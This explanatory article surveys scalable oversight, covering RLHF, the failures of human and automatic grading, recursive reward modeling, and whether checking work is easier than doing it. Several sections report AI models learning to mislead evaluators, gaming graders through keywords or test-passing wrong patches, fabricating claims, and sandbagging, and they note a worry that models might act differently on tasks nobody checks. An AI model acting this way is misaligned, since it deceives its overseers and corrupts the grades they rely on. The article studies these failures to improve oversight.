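# Training AI Models to Help People Check Harder AI Work

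## How people grade AI models, and where their grading fails

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers also use the term for the methods that try to solve this problem, and Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight". The problem exists because developers shape AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, largely by grading their output. Training makes models more likely to produce work that graders approve, which may be bad work if the graders can't tell good from bad. One proposal is to train a model to help people check work, using only checks that people can still grade, and then use that help on harder work.

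### From grades to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage it can continue a document, but it often won't do what a user asks. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes like this:

1. The model writes several outputs for one request, say two summaries of the same article.
2. People compare the outputs or give each one a score. Papers call these people evaluators, raters or labelers.
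3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' grades.
4. The first model writes a great many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The third step exists because training needs far more grades than people could give by hand. The reward model grades in their place, and it learns their mistakes as well as their good judgment.

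RLHF works well on ordinary requests. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), people preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to a model a hundred times larger without that training. OpenAI also noted in that post that RLHF depends on people judging the output accurately, which they may not be able to do when the task is to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

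Some grading no longer depends on people. In much of the training for mathematics and code, an automatic check has replaced the reward model. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what goes wrong with such checks. One of them tested an automated attacker on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair problems. On 28.5 percent of those tasks, the attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Plenty of other work has no automatic check, so a person, or a model standing in for one, still has to judge it.

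### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The evaluator tries 3, 1, 2 and gets 2, tries 9, 5, 7 and gets 7, and approves. A program that sorts the list and returns the item in the middle passes both tests, but given 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 when the right answer is 2.5. If the evaluator only tries lists of odd length, the correct program and the broken one always earn the same grade, so training doesn't favor the correct one. The broken one is also shorter and easier to write, so it will probably turn up more often among the model's attempts and receive more of the reward.

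Now take an evaluator with no blind spot who clicks the wrong button one time in five. This evaluator may well make more mistakes, and does less damage. Call the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves FP (false positives), and the share of right outputs that the evaluator rejects FN (false negatives). If the mistakes fall at random, a right output earns approval with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP. The difference is

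J = 1 − FP − FN

Common training algorithms compare each output with others for the same request, so learning depends on J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With both error rates at 20 percent, J is 0.6. The training signal is weaker than with perfect grading but points in the same direction, and longer training mostly makes up for the weakness. At J = 0 the model stops learning, and below zero it learns the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with the grades on 40 percent of its questions reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with clean grades. But a different model collapsed at 30 percent.

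Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grading errors with systematic ones. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader with planted errors. Random errors slowed the training but had little effect on the final result. For the systematic errors, the grader approved any answer, right or wrong, that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it, kept doing mostly sensible arithmetic, and stalled at 64.3 percent correct, by Gupta and Joshi's tally, against 85.6 percent with clean grading. When the word was "python", the model wrote pretend code followed by an invented result, and 0.6 percent of its answers were right.

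The grader's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it initially made fewer errors. Using a perfect grader at one training step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse took a perfect grader at every second step.

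These were automatic graders with artificial errors on an easy task. The result applies to people only if their mistakes are consistent, and there is decent reason to believe they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes a pilot in which programmers checked model-written code. They wrote 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs. The paper also lists earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. A model can learn to give its answers all of these qualities.

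### What happened with human evaluators

The main study, by Wen and colleagues, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at the work or only better at winning approval. In one task, the model picked between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators graded outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The researchers had the true answers, so they could count the mistakes.

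For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions with different reward models. One reward model was based on people's grades on that same task, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two replies. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human grades, so they counted passing the two easiest tests as an evaluator's approval.

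| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They put no less effort into checking programs, spending slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the program passed every test its evaluator wrote but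 only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, and its error was easy to spot.

This evidence from 2024 now deserves much less weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, the model lacked the information to answer in nearly nine out of ten cases. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Under those conditions, the model couldn't learn to be right and the reward model couldn't reward it for being right, so it could learn little except to sound convincing.

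They repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model, and moved to a newer base model at the same time. Accuracy then rose above 70 percent during training, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem statements.

Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because evaluators short of time can't check long articles either. That seems fair about the evaluator, but it doesn't address the model doing the work. People worry about cases where the model can do the work but the evaluator can't check it, and in this study the model mostly couldn't do the work. So the study is decent evidence that people are easy to fool once a model has learned how, but weak evidence about how often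 normal training teaches it.

Later work has found the same tendency in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose above 80 percent, but on a benchmark of political questions, weasel words also rose by about 10 percent and empty rhetoric by about 6 percent. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme case, rewarding models only for changing a receiver's belief. Against a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims on one test set rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Few developers would choose that reward on purpose, but evaluators give roughly the same one when they can't verify anything and judge an answer by whether it convinces them.

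### Long work, expert work, and work with no agreed answer

Scalable oversight was first defined as a problem of limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) imagines a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants the result they would be happiest with after examining it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quick signals such as visible dirt, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess under the rug. The owner can judge the work but doesn't have time to do it often, so the suggested remedies were to give a few careful grades and learn which quick signals predict them.

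*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder problem of reliably supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of grading might not help with such systems. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses "scalable oversight" to cover both the cost of frequent grading and the complexity of the work.

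An evaluator can get stuck for three reasons. First, the work may be long. Someone who hasn't read a book needs many hours to judge a summary of it, but they can understand each page, so more time or more evaluators would solve the problem.

Graders may also lack the expertise to judge the work. A clinician can often tell sound medical advice from advice based on debunked research, but a layperson can't, no matter how long they look at it.

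The remaining case is work that experts would disagree about even with unlimited time. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI post, raised economic policy in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policy is good. Choosing a research direction is similar. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the results using their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful.

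When work is long or requires expertise, a person with enough time or training could judge it correctly, so researchers can test whether some form of help brings an evaluator closer to that person's verdict. They can't do this when there is no agreed answer to score the help against. Real jobs tend to combine all three difficulties. For example, a large codebase is long, takes training to read, and contains design choices that good engineers disagree about.

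### Models that do more than a day's work

Models in late 2026 do work that takes a skilled person a day or more, so the problem already exists. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was this wide because the test was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In November, METR published new measurements with longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). By then, as Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish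 tasks that take a person about a working week, which is too much work for anyone to check in ten minutes.

Those tasks are tidier than most jobs, since a program can score them, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored holistically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that the tasks models handle with 80 percent reliability are only about one thirty-third and one forty-first as long as METR-based estimates imply. If that's right, models are much less dependable on long tasks than the chart suggests, which is a reason to check that work more carefully.

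Better models also make grading harder. Leike points out that people can't reliably evaluate harder work just because AI has improved. Automatic judges can even catch fewer errors as models improve. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent once the model writing them had become stronger.

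## The proposal: train an assistant on work people can check, then use it on harder work

A person who can't judge a 2,000-line program by reading it can still judge one claim about it, for example that a certain function crashes when a list is empty. The proposal is to train a model to make such claims, grading it only on claims people can check. People then use the model's claims to grade the whole program, train the next model on those better grades, and repeat.

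### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, gave the idea its formal version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and named it recursive reward modeling. It goes like this:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by grading its output without help, much as in RLHF.
2. At each later step k, the user grades the output of a new agent, Aₖ, with help from the previous one, Aₖ₋₁. A reward model learns to predict these assisted grades, and Aₖ trains on its scores.

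The assistant might help by summarizing a mass of data, interpreting the inner workings of the new agent, or solving a sub-problem that the user has separated from the main task. Leike and colleagues had in mind work that people can't judge directly, such as machine code, a corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late.

Aₖ does a piece of work, and Aₖ₋₁ helps a person judge it, so every agent in a long chain except the last is an assistant. The loose summary "each model helps train the next" can wrongly suggest that a model that writes short programs would go on to supervise one that writes long programs. A model that is good at writing short programs may not be good at explaining to a person what is wrong with a long one. A developer therefore has to plan backward from the work they want, identifying which checks would help a person grade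 it and, if those checks are themselves hard to grade, which further checks would help with them. The planning stops at a check that a person can grade alone, and training starts there.

The paper's first example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Grading a novel properly means reading all of it, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Each job produces far less text than a novel, and most educated people could do it themselves, so they can also grade it. In the second example, one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another reviews whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the result is new, and whether the paper reports it accurately. Grading this review is much harder, because the person has to tell a good review from a bad one in a field they may not know.

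The checks also have to cover everything that matters. If none of the novelist's assistants looks for plagiarism, copying an old novel is an easy way to get a high grade. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of things to check while another points out what it leaves out.

Developers could train these agents one at a time or all together. Training them one at a time is easier to follow, but an assistant that has finished training has only seen the output of older models, and a new model may make different mistakes. Leike and colleagues expected joint training to work better in practice, because the assistant keeps training on the output it has to help judge. The agents could even be copies of one model in different roles.

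Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) took an intermediate approach in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They first collected summaries written by people and trained a model to summarize. People then wrote critiques of that model's summaries, and a new model was trained to both summarize and critique. In the next round, people judged the model's critiques. Because one model does both jobs, it can in principle point out any flaw it is able to detect in its own summaries, but it will probably overlook the same problems when critiquing as when writing.

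Leike and colleagues warned readers not to take their paper as a plan that would align AI if someone carried it out. They presented it as a set of research questions. In August 2022 OpenAI, with Leike as one of the post's three writers, made recursive reward modeling its main direction within an actual plan, which had three pillars:

1. Train AI systems using human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to assist human evaluation.
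3. Train AI systems to do alignment research, meaning research on getting AI to do what people intend.

For the second pillar, OpenAI had already built a few assistants. One wrote chapter summaries so that someone who hadn't read a book could grade a summary of the whole book. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts, and a third wrote critiques. The third pillar depended on the second. OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with an assistant. Its researchers would therefore gradually shift from doing alignment research to reviewing research done by AI systems, and those systems would help align their own successors.

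OpenAI listed some serious limitations of its plan. An assistant could amplify its own subtle biases by passing them into the grades. Even the least capable model that could really help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use before the alignment problem is solved.

### Two rounds with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are made up to show how the parts fit together. They are not estimates of how well the method works.

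In the first round, a model reads functions of about 20 lines and reports bugs. Each report must give an input, the output the function returns for it, and the output it should return. An evaluator checks the report by running the function on that input, which takes about a minute. Of the model's first 1,000 reports, 300 are true. The evaluators grade all 1,000 in about 17 hours, nearly all correctly, and training on the grades produces a bug-finder whose reports on such functions are true 80 percent of the time.

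In the second round, a different model writes 2,000-line programs, and the evaluator has two hours for each. Program X has 20 bugs, most of them well hidden, and Program Y has 10, most of them easy to spot.

| | X, alone | X, with bug-finder | Y, alone | Y, with bug-finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs caught | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False reports to check | none | 7 | none | 5 |
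| False reports believed | none | 1 | none | 0 |
| Minutes spent checking reports | 0 | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| Minutes spent reading code | 120 | 60 | 120 | 84 |

On program X, the bug-finder files 20 reports, of which 13 are true. At three minutes each, checking them takes an hour. The evaluator confirms 12 of the true reports, wrongly dismisses the other, and believes one false report. In the remaining hour, the evaluator reads the code and finds three bugs that the bug-finder missed.

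The comparison between the programs matters more for training than either count. An evaluator working alone finds six bugs in X and eight in Y, so X gets the better grade and training favors well-hidden bugs. With the bug-finder, the evaluator counts 16 problems in X, one of them imaginary, and nine in Y, so Y correctly gets the better grade.

Nobody finds the last four bugs in X. Suppose all four come from functions that work on their own but not together, such as one that returns a time in seconds and another that expects milliseconds. The bug-finder trained on single functions, so it never saw a bug like this. Such bugs don't lower the grades, so further training on those grades won't remove them.

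In a longer chain of assistants, another model could write test scripts that run several functions together and show where they conflict. Such a script may be 100 lines long and contain mistakes, so the evaluator can't judge it at a glance, but the bug-finder from the first round can help check it. Leike said in his 2023 talk that if proving a bug exists takes a complicated test case, someone needs another assistant to look for bugs in the test case.

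In the talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can evaluate a level-one task alone, a level-two task with an assistant trained at level one, a level-three task with an assistant trained at level two, and so on. The chain may not have to be long. Leike thought level two alone would go very far. In a later post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), he aimed at models up to about 10,000 times beyond human level, as measured by the computing power used in training. He guessed this might take two or three steps of recursion, and said the 10,000 was also a rough guess.

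### The premises and the induction argument

The proposal depends on five premises:

1. People can grade the first assistance task without help.
2. Each assistance task is easier to grade than the base task it serves.
3. The assistant's help makes the evaluator more accurate.
4. Errors do not build up from one round to the next.
5. Training on better grades produces the behavior that people intended.

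They fit together like a proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true for every whole number by proving it for 1 and then proving that each case implies the next. If eₖ is the error rate of agent Aₖ at its own task, and ε is the highest error rate at which people can still rely on an agent, the aim is to show that eₖ ≤ ε for every k.

In the first case, people can grade A₁'s task (premise 1), and training on good grades produces an agent that does the task as intended (premise 5). So e₁ ≤ ε.

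Now suppose eₖ₋₁ ≤ ε. Then help from Aₖ₋₁ makes the evaluator accurate on the output of Aₖ (premise 3), and training on the evaluator's grades produces an Aₖ that does its own task as intended (premise 5). By premise 4, Aₖ meets the same standard ε, so eₖ ≤ ε and the same reasoning applies to k + 1.

Premise 2 is the reason to think such a chain exists. As developers work backward from the hard task, each check is easier to grade than the last, until they reach one that people can grade alone. Strictly, the premise should be that each check is much easier to grade, because if it were only slightly easier, the chain might need hundreds of rounds.

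Leike and colleagues wrote that if error accumulation is bounded and reward modeling produces aligned agents, then one can argue by analogy with induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. They left open whether error accumulation is bounded. Mathematical induction introduces no error from one case to the next, but a trained model only approximates what its graders wanted, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

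Premise 2 differs from another assumption in the same paper, that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Premise 2, which Saunders and colleagues call a key assumption, compares how hard two tasks are to judge, not how hard a task is to judge and to do. One assumption can hold without the other. For example, Leike and colleagues concede that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, yet a person may easily check a quotation that settles it.

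The first premise can fail without anyone noticing. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview, Filan described how people could try to train a model to write good critiques but accidentally train it to write critiques that sound good to them. If they then used its help to grade the next critic, they would get even better at picking out critiques that sound good. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and said he wanted to measure it, for example by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the method catches it. The invented bug-finder mostly avoids this problem because the evaluators run the code instead of relying on how convincing a critique sounds. Most of the novelist's assistants can't be tested this way, because people have to use their own judgment from the first round to decide whether a plot summary is fair or a character's development is convincing.

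Premise 3 is a matter for experiments, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results so far as promising but mixed.

Premise 5 has a problem that better assistants might make worse. In his 2023 talk, Leike pointed out that a model may be better than its trainers at telling which level a task belongs to. During level-three training, it could recognize a level-four task, which nobody can yet check, and behave in ways its trainers don't want on that task. Even if every other task were graded correctly, the model would not have learned to do what people wanted. Leike said he didn't know how to reliably tell which level a task is on.

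### AI grading without people, and hoping that training carries over

Many developers already have AI models grade other models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the standard version, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges outputs by rules people have written, and its judgments replace or supplement human ones. This is cheaper than relying on human feedback alone and can handle more data. But if the model's judgments fully replace people's, no person judges whether a given output is good. In the proposed cycle, the assistant supplies evidence, such as an input that crashes a function, and a person decides what it shows.

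That difference matters when the assistant is wrong. In the invented example, the evaluator rejected six of the seven false reports on program X. An AI grader working alone would have counted all seven as bugs. But the evaluator also dismissed a real bug, and one who is careless or lacks the needed expertise could easily introduce more errors than they correct. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues for using both people and AI because they have different strengths. It proposes assistance for human raters as well as "hybridization", which combines human and AI judgments.

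Assisted grading also becomes more like automatic grading as the chain gets longer. Leike and colleagues expected the person to do less and less of the evaluation and to leave more details to systems they had come to trust. After enough rounds, the person may only be approving a summary of summaries. Whether that still counts as human grading depends on whether the person could find an error by investigating, and on how often they investigate.

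The other alternative is to leave the evaluator as they are and rely on the model. Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about supervising AI on hard tasks, describes two broad directions. In scalable oversight, AI helps people supervise, while in generalization, people supervise the tasks they can judge well and the model applies what it learned to harder ones. OpenAI's July 2023 plan for its Superalignment team, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, included both. Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, describes the first as strengthening the overseer until it is more capable than the system, and the second as trying to get a strong system to learn the right thing from a weak overseer.

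OpenAI tested generalization by using a small model in place of the person. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. According to Leike, the larger model clearly outperformed the small one on a range of standard language tasks. But it was barely better at predicting which of two responses people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. He took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale, but noted that people differ from small models. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* adds that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate a small model's errors.

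In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike called it a "leap of faith" to rely on generalization for tasks people can't check. A very capable model would probably detect when people were doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to turn against them. He preferred to use generalization as a cross-check, or as a substitute where assisted grading isn't available.

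The cycle still requires models to generalize, but in smaller steps. The hypothetical bug-finder learned on 20-line functions and then had to work on 2,000-line programs, and a reward model always has to score outputs that no person has graded. The evaluator checks the bug-finder's reports, so they will find out if more of the reports are false on long programs, but they won't find out directly if it misses more bugs. The cycle therefore protects against false alarms better than pure generalization does, but its advantage is much smaller for omissions.

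The two approaches are also easy to combine. In one of Ansh's examples, a person compares two responses using a model's critiques and records how confident they are in their judgment. Developers then train a reward model only on the confident comparisons and count on it to generalize to the rest.

### How far developers have put it into practice

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's publications are the best test of that claim.

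In June 2024, OpenAI seemed close to completing one full turn of the cycle. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4*, it introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code, and said it was "beginning the work" of bringing such models into its RLHF grading. People would then have graded ChatGPT's answers with help from a trained assistant, and the next model would have learned from those grades. But in December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this earlier research was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

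OpenAI did deploy a code reviewer. It checks every proposed code change inside the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside. When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model with different tasks, much as in joint training. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) presented the reviewer as a practical implementation of scalable oversight.

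So an AI assistant does help people check AI work at a frontier lab, on a large scale. The other half of the cycle is to train the next model on the grades that people give with this help, but Trębacz and colleagues describe a different method. To train models that write code, OpenAI relies on automated checks, which it tunes to catch as many mistakes as possible even if they raise more false alarms. It tunes the reviewer that people see to raise fewer false alarms, since engineers ignore a tool that raises too many. The post warns against using one checker for both jobs, because a model trained too hard to pass its checks might learn to write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users.

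Bodkin and colleagues' claim is therefore correct if "scalable oversight protocols" means the full cycle, but too strong if the term includes any AI help with review. The claim also covers only what labs have documented. Labs publish little about how they collect grades, so one may be using assisted grades without saying so.

Google DeepMind's research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sets a demanding goal for amplified oversight. The grades should be as good as those a person would give if they understood every reason behind the system's output and had unlimited time to reflect. The agenda treats automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work, whereas OpenAI's 2022 plan made it the main aim. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still listed recursive reward modeling among "proposed mechanisms".

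A newer plan keeps the assistant but drops human grades from most of its training. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes how Transluce, an organization that studies the behavior of AI models, intends to train a model to answer questions about another model. One such question is whether the other model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse when it thinks it's being tested. The assistant would turn the question into a short program. The program might give the other model the same coding tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, have a judge score the replies from 0 to 10, and flag any kind of task where the label lowers scores by more than 1.5 points. The assistant would learn to predict the results of many such programs, and a person could run the code to check its answers.

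Steinhardt writes that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running a program always shows what its output is. This would satisfy the first premise without relying on anyone's judgment. But it only guarantees the program's output, not that the program measures the right thing. In the sandbagging example, the judge that scores the replies is itself a language model. Someone still has to decide whether a drop of 1.5 points on its scale is sandbagging, which is the kind of judgment the cycle was supposed to help people make.

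AI systems have taken on much of the labs' research, as OpenAI predicted for alignment work in the third of its pillars. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from Anthropic, describes AI agents that proposed their own ideas for improving generalization, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI planned to use assisted evaluation to keep that kind of approval meaningful. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore.

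## Is checking easier than doing?

OpenAI's plan for its researchers to review AI work instead of doing their own makes sense only if reviewing is easier. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, it takes both less labor and less insight. In his 2024 talk, Leike said that helping to evaluate work is also easier than producing it, so an AI assistant's help should be easier to evaluate than the work itself.

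### The analogy with NP problems

Suppose six towns lie in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F, and a road between each pair of neighbors. Someone looking for a round trip that visits every town exactly once suggests A, B, C, F, E, D and back to A. Checking this takes six look-ups, one per road, and a glance to see that no town appears twice. Finding the trip is easy too, because there are only 60 orders to try. With 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion orders, but checking one still takes only 20 look-ups. Some methods are faster than trying every order, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

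P is the class of problems that a computer can quickly solve, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Leike and colleagues cite this belief to support their assumption.

They also use it to explain what the assistants add. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes a piece of work x and a person judges it. This is like solving a problem of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where φ is the person's yes-or-no verdict. But a good program has to work on every input, so the problem is really

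∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that for every y, φ holds". Nobody can try every y. In recursive reward modeling, one agent proposes the program x, the assistant replies with an input y that might break it, and the person only has to judge whether x works on that y. Another round adds another quantifier: there is a program such that for every objection there is a good reply. With k rounds, the method can aim at problems with k alternating quantifiers. Mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of them, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method might cover a very general range of tasks. The comparison comes from earlier work on debate, where it supports a theorem about ideal players.

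The analogy holds only if the person can evaluate φ quickly and always gets it right. Real people make mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the person as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers, and says oversight methods should withstand both random and systematic errors. Adding quantifiers won't correct the systematic errors, because every agent in the chain trains on the same mistaken φ. The analogy also requires an assistant that finds a bad y whenever there is one, because the person sees only one y and "for every y" is a claim about all of them.

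Even if those assumptions hold, P ≠ NP would be weak evidence for the premise. NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture has no bearing on whether a novel or an economic policy is quick to check.

Checking can even be harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar point about tasks with many right answers. A model only has to produce one of them, while an evaluator has to judge the borderline cases correctly. The paper compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though its exact edge may still be hard to draw.

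The better reason to believe that checking is easier than doing is that producing work usually requires a search and judging it doesn't. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), anyone with a checker can produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between the two jobs is the effort the search takes. For creative work, the check is only a rough judgment of quality, so using it to choose outputs raises their average quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is right.

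Measurements also suggest that checking is easier, but the evidence is weaker than it first seems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. With few exceptions, each model judged a larger share of steps accurately than it had gotten right. But a model needs very little skill at checking to do this. If it approved every step, its two scores would be equal, and if it had gotten most steps wrong, it could score higher at checking than at solving by rejecting every step.

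### Confirming a flaw, finding one, and ruling flaws out

Suppose a payroll program of 50,000 lines works perfectly, except that it pays people twice if they change jobs on February 29. An evaluator who is told about this flaw can confirm it in a minute by entering that case. Finding it without a tip is much harder, because the evaluator has to think of testing a job change on a leap day or notice the problem in the code.

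Ruling out every flaw is harder still. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take nearly 600 years. The puzzle with the towns has the same asymmetry. Someone can show that a map has a round trip by producing one, but nobody knows a quick way to prove that a map has no round trip that works for every such map.

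An assistant that points out flaws helps evaluators a lot, because people are bad at finding flaws themselves. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in AI-written data analyses. They didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the safety-critical ones. Most didn't notice that the AI had ignored seasonality when analyzing peak sales, although seasonality obviously matters in marketing. Nobody noticed which features the AI had left out of its model.

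Confirming a flaw is easy only if there is something to run or look up. OpenAI tested whether a trained critic helped people spot faulty code, but didn't let them run the code or write tests, so they had to follow the critic's reasoning in their heads. They did slightly better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been noise.

Reports of omissions are also hard to confirm. If an assistant reports that a program never checks for expired passwords, the evaluator may have to read the whole program to confirm it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through a paper's code and finding discrepancies, but one described such a finding as a problem "if true". AI models also have trouble confirming problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI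 programming, concludes that they are better at finding and even fixing bugs than at establishing which of their findings are real.

The cycle is much less useful for ruling flaws out. Suppose half of all programs have a serious flaw, and the assistant finds it nine times in ten. If the assistant reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it finds the flaw only three times in ten, the chance is still about 41 percent. The evaluator gets the same empty report in both cases, so they need to know how often the assistant misses flaws to interpret it. Developers can plant flaws and see how many the assistant catches, but Leike warned that making planted flaws natural is quite difficult.

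People's ratings aren't fully reliable either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's critic models found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. Training can tolerate some rating mistakes because it mostly needs better programs to earn better grades on average. Someone deciding whether to pay 10,000 employees with a particular program needs to know whether that program works correctly.

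### Critiques of critiques

A person who can't judge a critique might still be able to judge a critique of that critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each step is easier than the last. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied RLHF.) They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full time as data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions.

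In the first stage, a person answered a question alone and wrote out their reasoning. In the second, someone else read two of these answers, wrote a critique, and gave their own answer. In the third, someone read two answers and two critiques, critiqued the critiques, and gave their own answer. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage.

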